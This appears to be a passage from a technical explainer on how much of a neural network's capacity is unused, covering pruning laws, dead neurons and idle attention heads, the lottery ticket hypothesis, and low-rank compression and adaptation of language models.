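Without the layer, the total simply passes through unchanged. Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty (2025), in *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models*, compared the removal of layers, of whole rows and columns of the weight matrices, and of single weights. They used ten models with 1.3 to 30 billion parameters, removed between 10% and 90% in steps of ten, and did not retrain. They summarize the results in a formula:

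score after pruning = score before · P₀ · (1 − r)^α

Here r is the share removed, α determines how fast the score falls, and P₀ corrects for the curve not starting exactly at the original score. For reasoning tests, α is 0.22 and P₀ is 0.95, so a model that loses half its parameters should keep 0.95 · 0.5^0.22, or 82%, of its score. For CoQA, a test with questions about a passage, α is 2.42 and P₀ is 1.45, so the model should keep 27%.

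Sengupta and colleagues conclude that reasoning is more robust to pruning than question answering. The format of the tests probably explains part of the gap. All five reasoning tests are multiple-choice, and guessing scores 50% on two of them and 25% on the other three, or 35% on average. One seven-billion-parameter model in the study scored 64% before pruning, so it would have kept 55% of its score even if pruning had reduced it to guessing. CoQA, a question-answering test, requires a written answer, so guessing scores close to zero. Another of their experiments shows the same contrast between two question-answering tests, with an α of 3.53 for CoQA and only 0.52 for the multiple-choice CommonsenseQA.

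The formula explains 90% of the variation when single weights are removed but only 20% when layers are removed, partly because the layer-removal method used can switch abruptly to a different set of layers as r increases. Beyond 70 to 80% removal, scores approach chance with every method, and the formula no longer applies.

The CommonsenseQA experiment used GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture-of-experts model. Removing whole layers, with all their experts, did about as much damage as it does in ordinary models. The formula gives 64% of the average score after half the layers are removed. One could also remove single experts and let the model send their tokens to the remaining ones. The obvious candidates would be experts that rarely receive a token from the sample text, but these might hold facts that rarely come up, since the idle weights in such models seem to store facts.

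Developers who prune a model to make it smaller usually retrain it afterwards, often by distillation, which means training it to reproduce a larger model's predictions. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) describes this approach for a Polish language model, and Meta used it to make its small Llama-3.2 models from Llama-3.1-8B. When Sengupta and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-3B again without retraining, its scores dropped sharply before they had removed 20%. Perhaps the first pruning had removed most of the unused capacity, although the scores of Phi-3-mini, another small and efficient model, also dropped quickly.

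### Neurons and heads that do nothing

Researchers can also look for idle parts directly. Voita and colleagues ran the OPT models on text from Wikipedia, Reddit, court opinions, medical abstracts, the European Parliament, mathematics problems and computer code. In some layers in the first half of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of the neurons never activated. Nearly every neuron in the second half activated at least once.

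One suggested explanation for the inactive neurons in early layers is that these layers mostly detect simple patterns, such as particular words, and there are not enough of these patterns to occupy all the neurons. Many of the active neurons in these layers do respond to only a handful of tokens. For example, one detects "weather" in its various spellings. The largest model has 5,351 of these token detectors.

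OPT uses ReLU, which makes it easy to tell whether a neuron is active. Most newer models use smoother functions that rarely output exactly zero. Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Aurora*, therefore call a neuron dead if its average activity is less than 5% of what is typical for its layer and further training would hardly change its weights. In Rnj-1, which has 8.3 billion parameters, about 5,630 of the 524,288 neurons (1%) were dead, nearly all of them in the first ten layers. In Laguna-XS.2, a mixture-of-experts model, 28% of the neurons in the first layer were dead, but the neurons in its experts were generally well used. Almost exactly the same neurons were dead on web pages, code and mathematics.

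Dewulf and colleagues attribute the dead neurons to the training algorithm, not to how much the models had to learn. Developers trained both public models with Muon, an algorithm that sets how far each weight moves at every step. Under Muon, a neuron that receives small updates can keep receiving them until it contributes almost nothing. When the researchers trained their own models with a modified algorithm that gives every neuron in a layer an equally large update, no neurons died. Their model with 1.1 billion parameters also did slightly better, averaging 57.2% on eight tests instead of 56.0%. On this account, dead neurons are capacity that would have helped the network but that training failed to use. The researchers call their check of the two public models preliminary, because it is hard to tell from the final weights alone whether a neuron is dead or has finished learning.

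Developers can also produce inactive neurons deliberately. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) penalizes neuron activity during training to make models cheaper to run. At the recommended penalty strength, more than 30% of neurons stayed at zero throughout a training step of about a million tokens. The number of inactive neurons therefore depends heavily on how developers trained the model, and is a poor measure of how large a network the task requires.

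Attention heads can be inactive in a different way. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so they can't all be zero. But the head can put nearly all the weight on the first token and extract almost nothing from it, which makes its output close to zero.

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, looked for inactive attention heads in 14 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They compared 12 ways of identifying these heads by setting the heads' outputs to zero while the models answered MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On average, they could switch off 12% of heads (range about 6% to 21%) and keep accuracy within one percentage point of the original. Looking only for heads that concentrate their attention on the first token would have found less than 5%. The most reliable sign of an inactive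 head was an output much smaller than that of other heads in the same layer.

This is better evidence that heads are idle than switching them off and measuring the score, because other parts of a network can compensate for the loss of a working head. A head whose output was already close to zero leaves little to compensate for. But the researchers chose the heads separately for each question, so the 12% is not a fixed set that they could delete. They describe an earlier experiment in which removing one head of Llama-2-7B made no difference on Wikipedia text but affected the model's predictions on computer code. *Sharing Matters* found that neuron activity also depends on the input, and often differs even between tokens of the same input.

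### The robot that lost half its language layers

The results are quite different if researchers retrain the model for a single task. In *Drop-Then-Recovery*, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied models that control robot arms. These models take camera images and a short instruction, such as "pick up the cup", and output movements. Developers usually build them around an existing language model.

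Researchers deleted every second layer from the language part of OpenVLA-OFT, a robot-control model, leaving 16 of 32. They then trained the reduced model on demonstrations of the tasks in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tests. After the same number of training steps, the full model succeeded in 95.0% of attempts and the reduced model in 98.3%. With only the first and last language layers left, the success rate was still 95.1%. Deleting half the layers of the vision part did much more harm, reducing success to 83.9%, although the deleted layers held less than 4% of the model's parameters.

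The full model relied on the deleted language layers, though a smaller model could learn the same tasks without them. When the researchers also removed layers from a fully trained model without retraining it, success on one group of LIBERO tasks fell from 98% to 78% without four of the layers, and to 18% without eight.

LIBERO is also a weak test of what the smaller model had lost. The full model already succeeded nearly every time, and a model with far more ability than the tasks require can't score much higher than one with just enough. Sun, Feng and colleagues attribute their results partly to this saturation. The smaller model's higher score doesn't show that the extra layers were harmful, since a smaller model may learn more in a fixed number of training steps.

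The tasks are also narrow. Their instructions are short and follow a few templates, and the retraining covered the same kind of tasks as the test. The original language model could presumably answer history questions or translate a letter, but nobody checked whether the reduced one still could. The deleted layers may have been needed for such tasks even if they weren't needed for LIBERO.

More varied tests did reveal losses. The researchers removed half of the 18 language layers from another robot model, π0.5, and tested it on a version of LIBERO with altered conditions. Average success fell from 81.4% to 77.6%. The reduced model scored 5.1 points below the full one when the instructions changed and 10.6 points below it when the arm started in a different position. The language layers had apparently been helping with movement. On another set of simulated tasks, the loss was 0.6 points in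 the easy versions and 6.6 in the hard ones.

The team also tested π0.5 on a real robot arm that sorted parcels. The full model succeeded in 38 of 60 grasps in one layout and 45 of 60 in another, while the reduced model succeeded in 39 and 43. These differences are too small to show which model was better.

### What the scores leave out

Averages over several tests can hide severe damage to a model. Kwek and Yin (2025), in *COMPACT*, applied several pruning methods to Qwen2.5-0.5B without retraining. After one method removed 9% of the parameters, the model kept 84% of its average score on seven tests, but its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, fell from 34.9% to 0.4%. After a different method removed 36%, the model kept 59% of its average score, barely above the 57% that random guessing would have achieved.

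Their own method did much better, keeping 98% of the average score and an accuracy of 28.7% on GSM8K after removing 11% of the parameters. It works partly by deleting the rarest tokens from the model's vocabulary and ignoring them when calculating which neurons matter. The seven tests consist mostly of common words, so their scores would hardly change if the model became worse at handling unusual ones.

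Pruning could also erase rare facts without anyone noticing. SparseGPT and Wanda score each weight using 128 passages of 2,048 tokens, about 262,000 tokens in total. Hardly any of the obscure facts a large model has stored will appear in so little text. A weight needed only to recall the founding year of a small museum would probably score low, and the usual tests would not reveal its loss. Singh and colleagues found the same kind of hidden damage after rounding.

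The passages are also overwhelmingly in English, which may help explain why pruning can do much more damage to a model's performance in a language like Swahili. Each passage has only 2,048 tokens, so the choice of weights to remove doesn't account for how well the model can use something it read 50,000 tokens earlier. A test made up of short questions doesn't measure this either. To find out what pruning has damaged, a developer would have to test each of these abilities separately.

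### When removal fails

A model that fails after pruning may still have had unused capacity, because the method may have removed the wrong parts. Anyone who had tried only magnitude pruning on OPT-175B would have thought that it needed half of its weights that could in fact be removed. The choice of what to remove can matter even when the model is retrained. When Sun, Feng and colleagues kept only two of π0.5's 18 language layers and retrained the model, its success rate was between 81.9% and 92.2%, depending on how they chose the two.

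Sometimes no choice of neurons to remove will delete one skill and keep another, because the network does not divide its skills neatly among its neurons. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, trained small networks on two groups of puzzles, each about whether certain binary digits include an odd number of ones. They tried to keep the skill needed for the hardest puzzle in the first group and delete its counterpart in the second by removing the neurons that mattered least for the first puzzle. Performance on that puzzle usually fell quickly, though a little retraining restored it. Even after they had pruned as far as they could while preserving the first skill, a little training could often restore part of the second. The networks differed only in their random starting weights, but how closely the two skills were entangled varied from network to network.

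Michaud and colleagues then trained a network further on the first puzzle, with a penalty that pushed all the weights of a neuron towards zero together. This concentrated the skill in fewer neurons. They could then remove many more neurons without harming the first skill, and the second skill did not come back. The puzzle's difficulty and the network's size had not changed, so the number of neurons that could be removed had depended on how training distributed the skill.

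## Small subnetworks that can be trained on their own

If a pruned network works as well as the original, training the small network from the start would take less computation. Researchers who tried this with new random weights usually got a less accurate network. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018), Frankle and Carbin avoided this drop in accuracy by giving each remaining weight the same starting value it had in the large network.

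### Winning tickets

The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a dense network (one with no weights removed) contains a much smaller subnetwork that could have learned the task alone. If trained from its original random starting weights, this subnetwork would reach at least the full network's test accuracy in no more training steps.

To state this formally, let θ₀ be the starting weights and m a mask, which has a 1 for every weight to keep and a 0 for every weight to remove. The full network reaches its lowest loss on held-out data after j steps, with a test accuracy of a. The subnetwork starts from m · θ₀ and gets there after j′ steps, with an accuracy of a′. The hypothesis is that some mask satisfies

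j′ ≤ j, a′ ≥ a, and number of 1s in m ≪ number of weights

Frankle and Carbin call such a subnetwork a winning ticket, because it was lucky in its random starting weights. They looked for winning tickets with a procedure called iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Choose random starting weights and save a copy.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove the 20% of the remaining weights that are closest to zero.
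4. Reset the others to their saved starting values.
5. Repeat from step 2 until few enough weights are left.

After n rounds, a share of 0.8ⁿ of the weights remains, or about 21% after seven rounds and 3.5% after fifteen.

The first test used LeNet, a network with 266,000 weights that recognizes handwritten digits. A subnetwork with 21% of the weights reached its lowest held-out loss 38% sooner than the full network. One with 13.5% was 0.3 percentage points more accurate than the full network. Accuracy didn't fall back to the full network's level until only 3.6% of the weights remained.

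Two controls show that the choice of weights and their starting values both matter. When Frankle and Carbin kept the mask but drew new random starting weights, accuracy began to fall below the original when 21% of the weights remained, compared with 2.9% for the winning tickets. When they chose the weights at random, the network learned more slowly and less well as they removed more weights.

The same pattern appeared in three somewhat larger networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They stayed above their original accuracy until only about 2% of the weights were left. Two of them, when moderately pruned, did well even with new starting weights, so the choice of which weights to keep may also help on its own.

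Frankle and Carbin found that the weights in winning tickets moved further during training than the other weights, so the winning tickets' weights were not simply almost right from the beginning.

Their procedure does not save any training, because finding the ticket requires training the network 15 times or more. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) conclude that winning tickets exist broadly, but that years of work have not produced a practical way to find them before training.

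### Resetting to an early checkpoint

The procedure failed in deeper networks unless Frankle and Carbin changed the training method. They found no winning tickets in VGG-19, an image classifier with 20 million weights, at its usual learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. With warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually from zero, they found winning tickets with as little as 1.5% of the weights.

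In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) repeated the comparison on several networks. The table gives the test accuracy of LeNet and VGG-16, a 14.7-million-weight relative of VGG-19.

| Network | Weights kept | Full network | Pruned, original start | Pruned, new start | Random weights kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 3.5% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 97.5% | 96.7% |
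| VGG-16 | 1.5% | 93.7% | 90.9% | 91.0% | 89.4% |
| VGG-16 with warmup | 1.5% | 93.4% | 93.2% | 90.7% | 90.1% |

In the second row, the original starting weights are no better than new ones. The same was true of ResNet-50, a classifier trained on the large ImageNet collection of photographs. Its pruned version was 2.4 points less accurate than the full network and only 0.3 points more accurate than a version with new starting weights.

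To find out why, Frankle and colleagues trained two copies of a network from the same starting weights but showed them the training images in different random orders. They blended the two sets of trained weights in various proportions. If all the blends work as well as the two copies, both copies are in the same valley of the loss. For every full network except LeNet, the blends were no better than guessing, so the order of the images had determined which valley the network ended up in.

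This probably explains the failures. The mask comes from a run that ended in one valley, and a new run from the same start may end in another, where different weights matter. Frankle and colleagues found that very sparse subnetworks matched the full network only when two copies of the subnetwork ended up in the same valley. They observed this correlation across a handful of networks and describe it as a potential explanation.

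When they made the copies a little later in training, both ended up in the same valley. They therefore changed step 4 to reset the weights to their values from an early checkpoint instead of the start, and called this rewinding. For VGG-16, a checkpoint 1.6% of the way through training was late enough for the pruned network to match the full one. ResNet-50 needed one at about 5.5%.

The same four researchers had already revised the hypothesis in *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). In the revised version, some subnetwork can match the full network if it starts from the full network's weights at an early step k and trains for the remaining steps. For ResNet-50, they found such a subnetwork with 30% of the weights.

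This is a weaker claim, because the full network has to do the first part of the training. By step k, the weights that the mask will remove have already influenced the ones it will keep, so we can't say that the small network would have been enough by itself. Frankle and colleagues now call these subnetworks "matching" rather than "winning tickets", because their weights are not random.

The random controls are better evidence that a network was larger than its task required. VGG-16 could match its full accuracy with a random 17% of its weights, while ResNet-20 needed 80%. But ResNet-20 has only 274,000 weights, so 17% of VGG-16 is still nine times as large as all of ResNet-20. A network as large as VGG-16 can lose most of its weights on a ten-class task without the remaining weights being a lucky ticket.

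*Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues, 2026) extended the original experiment to networks whose weights are probability distributions instead of single numbers, including a small vision transformer. In almost all cases, the pruned networks matched the full ones until about 10% of the weights were left. How much the mask and the starting weights mattered varied by model.

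### Subnetworks that need no weight training

A stronger version of the hypothesis is that a large random network contains a subnetwork that does the task well before any weights are trained. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2019) found that networks with untrained weights could do much better than chance when a mask was applied. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) was the first to match a trained dense network this way. It found a subnetwork of an untrained Wide ResNet-50 that was as accurate on ImageNet as a trained ResNet-34, a smaller network.

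*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020) proves that, for any target network with weights of limited size, a sufficiently large random network contains a subnetwork with about the same accuracy.

The reason is that one can approximate almost any number by adding up a selection from a list of random ones. Suppose the target network has a weight of 0.7 and the random network offers 0.9, −0.5, 0.31 and −0.12. Adding the first three gives 0.71. Four numbers allow 16 selections and 20 allow over a million, so a few more random weights make the approximation much more precise, and the random network does not have to be enormous. According to a later proof described in *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026), it needs to be twice as deep as the target and wider by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the target's size.

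Finding the mask is itself a kind of training. A common method gives each weight a score, adjusts the scores with the same kind of algorithm that normally adjusts weights, and keeps the weights with the highest scores. *Partially Frozen Random Networks Contain Compact Strong Lottery Tickets* (2024) notes that this takes slightly more computing resources than ordinary training, and that one can store the result as just the mask and the seed, the short number from which a computer can regenerate all the random weights.

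Everything the network has learned is therefore in the mask, which can hold up to one bit per weight. A random network with half its weights removed may have as little room for further learning as a trained network that keeps all its weights.

### Why the starting weights matter

In ordinary networks, it is hard to tell what makes a set of starting weights lucky. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026) studies this in networks small enough to interpret. Each input is either on or off. Some inputs belong to groups of four, and the network should answer "yes" if all four inputs in any group are on.

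The network first mixes its inputs, but Bebchuk and Shavit can undo the mixing and see how each neuron responds to each switch. After training, many neurons respond to the four switches in a group with a recognizable pattern of signs, which Bebchuk and Shavit call a code. Neurons that count towards "yes" often respond positively to all four switches, and neurons that count towards "no" respond positively to one and negatively to three.

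In one experiment, researchers trained a layer with 32 neurons and 512 weights, selected half of the weights with a curvature-based score, and reset those weights to their starting values. They then retrained this smaller network and compared it with other ways of using 256 weights.

| Network | Weights in the layer | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 16 neurons, all weights | 256 | 70.7% |
| 32 neurons, random half | 256 | 73.6% |
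| 32 neurons, selected half | 256 | 76.7% |
| 32 neurons, all weights | 512 | 77.1% |

Before retraining, the random and selected halves contained equally many near-codes (patterns with at most one wrong sign). But 69% of the places where a code eventually formed already had a near-code in the selected half, compared with 55% in the random half. When Bebchuk and Shavit used weights from an early checkpoint, the figure was 79%, which fits the finding that rewinding helps.

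In these networks, a winning ticket is therefore a set of places where the random weights happened to be nearly right. This would explain why new starting weights spoil the ticket. But a ticket does not determine which neuron ends up with which code, since a code often reappeared on a different neuron after retraining. Training also often discarded near-codes on neurons crowded with others, so being nearly right was not enough.

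A larger network has more places where a code could form, so more of them start out nearly right by chance. Frankle and Carbin had suggested something similar, without testing it, to explain why large networks are easier to train. If so, the surplus weights are useful during training even if the finished network can do without them. Bebchuk and Shavit do not claim this for large models, and compare their result to a now common cancer treatment when it had worked only in mice.

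### Training one weight in a hundred

The original hypothesis is about networks that start from random weights, but a pretrained language model gives a very different result. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B and two versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, the model attempts problems, a program checks its answers, and the weights change so that successful attempts become more likely.

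Adewuyi and colleagues trained a random 1% of a model's weights and froze the rest. They tried 20 random selections on mathematical problems and on sorting names alphabetically. Nearly all the selections did at least as well as training every weight. The selections overlapped very little. In the smaller model, each contained 4.9 million weights, and any two would share about 49,000.

They then tried smaller shares, with five random selections for each.

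| Share of weights trained | Weights trained, 0.5B model | Weights trained, 1.5B model | Compared with training all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 0.05% | 4.9 million to 247,000 | 15 million to 770,000 | Better, equal or slightly worse |
| 0.01% | 49,000 | 150,000 | Much worse |
| 0.001% | 4,000 | 15,000 | Training collapses |

The small selections needed learning rates 100 to 10,000 times higher than full training, and their training runs collapsed more often.

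These are not tickets in Frankle and Carbin's sense, because their procedure removes the other weights, while here the other 99% stay in place and do most of the computation for every token. The model could also already read, calculate and follow a format before this training began. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning needs to change only a small fraction of the weights in such a model, and that it hardly matters which ones, but it does not show that 1% of the model could solve the problems alone.

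This also does not show that the models had spare capacity, because Adewuyi and colleagues did not test whether the models got worse at anything else. They suspect that training randomly selected weights causes more forgetting than ordinary reinforcement learning, because it may force changes to weights that ordinary reinforcement learning would mostly leave unchanged.

Their explanation is that training only needs to move the model in a few independent directions, and that almost any large enough selection of weights can do this. For the sorting task, they estimated about 44 directions from the gradients, or proposed weight changes, at 150 training steps, a method that could not have found more than 150. The estimate also doesn't explain the collapse, since 49,000 weights seem like plenty for 44 directions.

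### A theorem about very wide layers

Wang, Luo and colleagues prove a much broader result in *A universal compression theory for lottery ticket hypothesis and neural scaling laws* (2025, published at ICLR 2026). Under certain assumptions, one can shrink a very wide layer to a tiny fraction of its width before training, and the small network will learn in almost exactly the same way as the large one. They call this the dynamical lottery ticket hypothesis.

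The proof extends the idea that one neuron with twice the outgoing weight can replace two identical neurons. Suppose three neurons have incoming weights of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, each with an outgoing weight of 1. We can delete the middle one and raise the other two outgoing weights to 1.5. The outgoing weights still add up to 3, and the average incoming weight is still 1.0. The average of the squared incoming weights hardly changes, from 1.007 to 1.010. If the activation function is smooth, the output hardly changes either.

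Keeping more neurons makes it possible to preserve the averages of higher powers as well, which makes the error shrink quickly. And if the weights stay within a fixed range, the neurons of a very wide layer have to crowd together, so there are always close neighbours to merge. For a layer of d neurons with m weights each and a permitted error of ε, the number of neurons needed grows no faster than

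(log(d / ε))ᵐ

This growth is polylogarithmic. The smaller network is not strictly a subnetwork of the original, because the merged neurons have new outgoing weights and training has to rescale their updates to match. In a test with a function of two variables, Wang and colleagues reduced a layer from 10,000 neurons to 1,000, and the two networks' losses were nearly indistinguishable throughout training.

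The theorem requires the trained network's output to depend smoothly on its starting weights. Wang and colleagues expect this to hold for smooth networks and a limited number of training steps, but have not proved it in general. ReLU is not smooth, but their experiments with it worked. The proof covers a single wide layer, and how far a deep network could be shrunk is an open question.

The bigger obstacle is the exponent m. The formula leaves out a constant factor, but ignoring it and setting ε to 1 gives a rough sense of scale. For 10,000 neurons with three weights each, the formula gives about 780 neurons. With five weights each, it gives 66,000, which is more than the original layer had, and neurons in large language models have thousands of weights.

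Wang and colleagues hope that the effective number of dimensions is much lower in practice, and cite estimates of around 10 for language data. But even with m = 10, a layer would need more than three quadrillion neurons before the formula gave any saving. Real layers may be easier to compress than this worst case, but the theorem does not show this. The compression algorithm is also too slow for neurons with many weights.

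The theorem also can't apply to every large model for a more basic reason. If a model has memorized 3.6 bits of random text per weight, no model a thousandth of its size could store the same text at similar precision. The theorem doesn't contradict this because it keeps m fixed while the layer gets wider. When developers widen a transformer, each neuron usually gets more weights too.

### Whether the other weights are idle

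A winning ticket's success does not show that the rest of the original network was idle, because the ticket is a different network, trained separately. Similarly, the robot-control model relied on layers it could have learned to do without.

In one run by Bebchuk and Shavit, the full network had an accuracy of 97.8%. When they reset a quarter of the first layer's weights to their starting values and retrained them on their own, accuracy was 96.3%, so a much smaller network was nearly enough. But when they kept the same quarter at its trained values and deleted the rest without retraining, accuracy fell to 72.5%, so the full network had been using the other three quarters.

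A network can use extra weights to solve the same problem several times. *A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling* (2023) found that the loss of some small networks fell in proportion to 1/width, and traced this to several winning tickets inside the same network. Each ticket makes its own errors, and averaging the tickets' answers cancels some of the errors out. If the errors are independent, averaging four tickets cuts the squared error to a quarter. Any one ticket could do the task alone, but the others still make the answer more accurate.

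Extra weights do not always help in this way, since Frankle and Carbin's tickets were often more accurate than the full networks. Their networks also had only one task, which the test covered. A language model can use the weights outside a ticket for something the test doesn't cover, such as a rare fact or another language.

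## How many directions in weight space a model needs

A network can have redundancy that can't be found by examining its weights one at a time. The score of the twin neurons depends only on the sum of their two outgoing weights, so raising one weight by 0.3 and lowering the other by 0.3 leaves the score unchanged. The difference between the two weights is therefore redundant. Measures based on rank and curvature count such combinations of weights, called directions, instead of individual weights.

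### The rank of a matrix

A layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights. The rank of the matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. If the matrix has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), the second output is always twice the first, so the rank is 1. A matrix W with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5) has rank 2, but it is close to rank 1 because its two outputs are usually similar.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) makes this precise. It splits any matrix into pieces of rank 1 and gives the size of each, called its singular value. For this matrix,

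W = 9 · A + 1 · B

where A has the rows (½, ½), (½, ½) and B has the rows (½, −½), (−½, ½). A responds only to the sum of the two inputs and B only to their difference. Without B, every entry of W becomes 4.5. By a theorem that *Different Prompts, Different Ranks* (2026) cites, keeping the largest pieces always gives the closest matrix of that rank. Here the larger piece has 81/82 of the matrix's energy (the sum of its squared entries), or about 99%.

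A matrix of rank r with m rows and n columns is the product of two thinner matrices, which together contain

r · (m + n) numbers instead of m · n

Replacing a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns by the product of two smaller matrices saves space only if the rank is below 2,048. Removing 20% of the parameters this way leaves 40% of the directions, and removing half leaves 25%.

### Why trained matrices look full-rank

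Trained weight matrices rarely have low rank. In *Revealing the Utilized Rank of Subspaces of Learning in Neural Networks*, Garg, Koguchi and colleagues (2024) examined 16 image classifiers trained on ImageNet and found that their layers averaged between 81% and 99% of the highest possible rank.

Training starts from random weight matrices, which have full rank and whose singular values follow a known pattern, the Marchenko–Pastur law. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) looks for departures from this pattern in three language models and treats them as signs of learning. As the title suggests, small singular values can matter too, so one can't discard them as noise left over from the random start.

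Theory suggests that training may leave much of the starting matrix unchanged. *Compressible Dynamics in Deep Overparameterized Low-Rank Learning & Adaptation* (2024) proves that, in simplified networks, learning changes only a small set of directions in each matrix. The size of this set depends on the rank of the relationship the network has to learn. Real networks fit this only in part. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures* (2025) found low-rank structure in one type of attention matrix in a vision transformer, but only in the deeper layers.

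The data can also leave directions unused. Suppose the two inputs to W are always equal. Their difference is then always zero, so B contributes nothing. The layer uses only one direction, although its matrix has rank 2. Garg and colleagues find the subspace (the set of directions) that a layer's real inputs occupy, and the one that its outputs occupy. They make these subspaces as small as they can without losing more than a set amount of accuracy at each step, usually 0.1 percentage points, and remove the part of the weight matrix that lies outside them. They call the rank of what remains the utilized rank. Fine-tuning then recovers most of the accuracy lost over all the steps.

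The vision transformer ViT-B-16 used 35% of its available rank on average, and the larger ViT-L-16 used only 20%. After factorization and fine-tuning, ViT-L-16 kept its accuracy of 79.5% with a quarter of its original parameters. DeiT-Tiny, a much smaller vision transformer, used 86% of its rank and could lose only 1% of its parameters.

The utilized rank seems to depend on the task as well as the network. VGG11 has about 9 million parameters and VGG19 has 20 million, but when trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, both used about 2.5 million. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, utilization was 10 to 20 percentage points higher. A vision transformer used 35% of its rank when trained only on ImageNet, and 69% after pretraining on a more general collection of images.

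Removing the unused directions also removes the layer's response to inputs outside the subspace, such as readings from a broken sensor that make the two inputs to W differ.

### Compressing language models

The closest matrix is often the wrong one to keep. Suppose the inputs to W are (1, 1) and (20, −20).

| Pieces kept | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (20, −20) | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
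| A and B | 9, 9 | 20, −20 | 0 |
| A only | 9, 9 | 0, 0 | 800 |
| B only | 0, 0 | 20, −20 | 162 |

Dropping A causes less error than dropping B, even though B has the smaller singular value, because the inputs differ from each other much more than they agree. SVD-LLM, a widely used method, therefore rescales the matrix according to its inputs before decomposing it. Each singular value then equals the error from dropping that piece, which here would be 28.3 for B and 12.7 for A.

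*Cross-Layer Subspace Coupling for LLM Compression* (2026) compared compression methods on Pythia-1.4B, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. Ranking the methods by the error in the weights put them in the wrong order. One method matched the original weights 37% more closely than SVD-LLM, but its perplexity was 3.2 times as high. The error in the layers' outputs did predict which methods would do well.

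Even the better methods do noticeable damage. *SVD-Surgeon* (Safari and Hutter, 2026) adds a correction to SVD-LLM. It adjusts the singular values of the remaining pieces to compensate for the dropped ones, much as SparseGPT adjusts the weights it keeps. The table gives the resulting perplexity of OPT-6.7B.

| Parameters removed | SVD-LLM | SVD-LLM with correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.86 | 10.86 |
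| 20% | 12.05 | 12.01 |
| 50% | 21.22 | 16.90 |
| 80% | 6,778 | 280 |

LLaMA-2-7B did worse than OPT-6.7B, with its perplexity rising from 5.47 to 8.38 when SVD-LLM removed 20% of its parameters. Pruning single weights, by comparison, can remove half of a large model's weights with little harm. Part of the gap arises because low-rank compression replaces each matrix with two smaller ones, so removing 20% of the parameters means discarding 60% of the directions in every square matrix. OPT-6.7B still worked fairly well after losing that many directions.

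Models compressed with more recent methods still perform worse than the originals. *Per-Matrix Optimality Is Not Enough* (2026) reports lower perplexity than earlier SVD methods at every compression level tested, but all its compressed models scored well below the original on other tests. It recommends against treating those scores as evidence that the models kept their abilities. *IO-SVD* (2026) combines a smaller reduction in rank with quantization, because the harm from removing directions grows increasingly severe as more are removed.

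### The rank of a change

A full-rank model may need only a low-rank change to learn something new. This is the idea behind low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the usual way of training the adapters mentioned earlier. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA

If B has r columns and A has r rows, the change has rank at most r. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-1 change requires training 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The resulting matrix W′ generally still has full rank.

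Researchers developed LoRA after measuring the intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning. To measure it, they restrict training to d random directions in weight space. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that achieves a chosen fraction of ordinary fine-tuning's performance, often 90%. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 200 directions were enough for RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million parameters.

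For reasoning, the number can be even smaller. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained a rank-1 change to a model with 32 billion parameters and recovered 73% to 90% of the reasoning performance of full fine-tuning. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further with a method called TinyLoRA. It takes the two largest SVD pieces of each weight matrix and recombines them using fixed random matrices P₁, P₂ and so on:

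W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

Here U, Σ and V come from the decomposition of W and stay frozen. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, which many matrices can share.

Training 13 of these numbers, which take up 26 bytes, with reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the GSM8K word problems from 76% to 91%. Training 120 raised it to 95%. Training on written solutions instead reached only 83% and 84%, respectively. The researchers' explanation is that a written solution contains many details irrelevant to getting the answer right, which the model cannot distinguish from those that matter. In reinforcement learning, the only useful information is whether each attempt was right, which is at most one bit, so a smaller change to the model can store it.

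Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that the model already had the mathematical knowledge and that the 26 trained bytes changed its style, for example by making its answers longer. This is probably right, because in another of their experiments, with a different prompt format, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before any training. Some of the 15-point gain may therefore have come from learning how to present an answer. The gain was still substantial on harder problems, where average accuracy across six tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 numbers and to 53.2% with 196, compared with 55.2% for full fine-tuning.

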